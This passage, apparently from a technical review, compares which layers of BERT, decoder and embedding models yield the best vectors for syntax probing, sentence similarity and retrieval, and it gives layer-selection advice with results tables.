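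Rizwan and colleagues also trained linear probes to identify each input word. The probes were most accurate in the early layers and least accurate in the middle, then improved before declining again at the end. Voita and colleagues had found this late recovery only in their masked model. The models Rizwan and colleagues tested are much larger, and linear probes measure something different from clusters, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But a late recovery of word identity is no longer good evidence that masked training caused it.

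Lin and colleagues found that in LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B, the last layer was never the best at matching people's ratings of sentence similarity, while the one before it was the best or close to it. They link this to the last layer's role in predicting the next word. This supports the training-task explanation, but here the drop in scores is mainly at the final layer, not across the upper half of the network.

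Training an embedding model directly improves the last layer's vectors as representations of whole texts. In *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think*, Zhang, Kam and colleagues (2026) tested how well Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B, which represents both text and images, could find the right document page for a query when the pages were given as images. The table shows the average retrieval score, out of 100, when all the vectors came from one layer.

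| Layer | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 48.6 | 62.3 | 64.8 | 60.7 | 72.3 | 76.3 | **80.1** |

The embedding model's score dips at layer 16, just past the middle, and is highest at the last layer. Zhang and colleagues also compared it with a related model trained to generate text, this time using only the last-layer vectors of individual tokens. On document pages, the embedding model scored 68.7 and the text-generating model scored 7.9. The two models have the same architecture and starting weights, so the gap is strong evidence that training determines how useful the last layer is for comparing texts.

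In another experiment, the main vector for each query and page always came from the last layer, and only the additional token vectors came from lower layers. The score stayed between 79.4 and 80.2 whichever layer supplied the token vectors. This does not show that all layers are equally good, because the main vector alone scores 79.3.

In *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026) compared 31 models by tracking the main directions of variation in their vectors from layer to layer. These directions changed course most sharply at 56% of the depth on average in embedding models built on encoders like BERT, and at 89% in those built on left-to-right models. The researchers did not measure which layers were best at the tasks, but the difference is a reason not to carry a layer choice over from one type of model to the other.

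These studies show that the middle layers of a language model don't always provide its best vectors. They don't overturn the results for syntax in BERT, because they use different models and mostly test whether whole texts have similar meanings, whereas BERT's middle layers do best on probes for grammatical structure.

### When to choose a middle layer

A middle layer is a reasonable default for extracting syntax from BERT without fine-tuning. Several kinds of trained probe score highest on layers 6 to 9 of BERT-base, and the choice within that range rarely changes the score by more than a point or two. A middle layer is a less reliable choice for clustering, where the best layer depends heavily on the target, and for whole-text properties such as domain, where the last layer can score well.

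If labelled data is available, testing the layers is better than relying on a default. Using different examples for this test and the final evaluation avoids inflating the score by choosing the layer that happens to do best on the evaluation data. Batra and colleagues automated layer selection with a method that chooses several layers and joins their vectors. It first fits a linear regression to each layer, using 20% of the training data, and picks a layer with low error and evenly spread variation. It then adds layers that reduce the remaining error without repeating information from those already chosen.

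For BERT-base, the method selected layers 7, 8, 11 and 12 for identifying the topic of a request to a voice assistant, and layers 7, 8, 10 and 11 for identifying emotions. Across the text classification tasks, it improved on the last layer by an average of 2.5%. The researchers also tried all 220 sets of three layers on these two tasks, and the method's selection scored within 1.2 and 1.7 percentage points of the best set.

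The gains were larger in two deeper models that also learned by filling in masked words. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on seven text classification tasks.

| Vectors | BERT-large (24 layers) | ModernBERT (22 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 67.6 | 54.3 |
| Last four layers joined | 71.0 | 56.3 |
| Four selected layers joined | 73.3 | 64.9 |

The paper reports an average of 70.1 for BERT-large's last four layers, but the seven individual scores average 71.0. More than half of BERT-large's improvement therefore comes from using four layers instead of one, without selecting which ones. Joining layers also gives the classifier four times as many numbers, so the improvement does not show that the last layer is worse than any particular lower layer.

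For ModernBERT, using layers from different depths mattered far more than finding exactly the right ones. On the voice-assistant task, the last layer scored 78.1% and the last four scored 79.2%, while four random layers scored 93.9% and the four selected layers scored 94.5%.

The last layer is the natural choice when a researcher fine-tunes the whole model, because training can adapt that layer to the task. It is also the natural choice for embedding models whose training already targets it. For a left-to-right model without such training, the layer just below the top is a better starting point than the middle for comparing sentence meanings.
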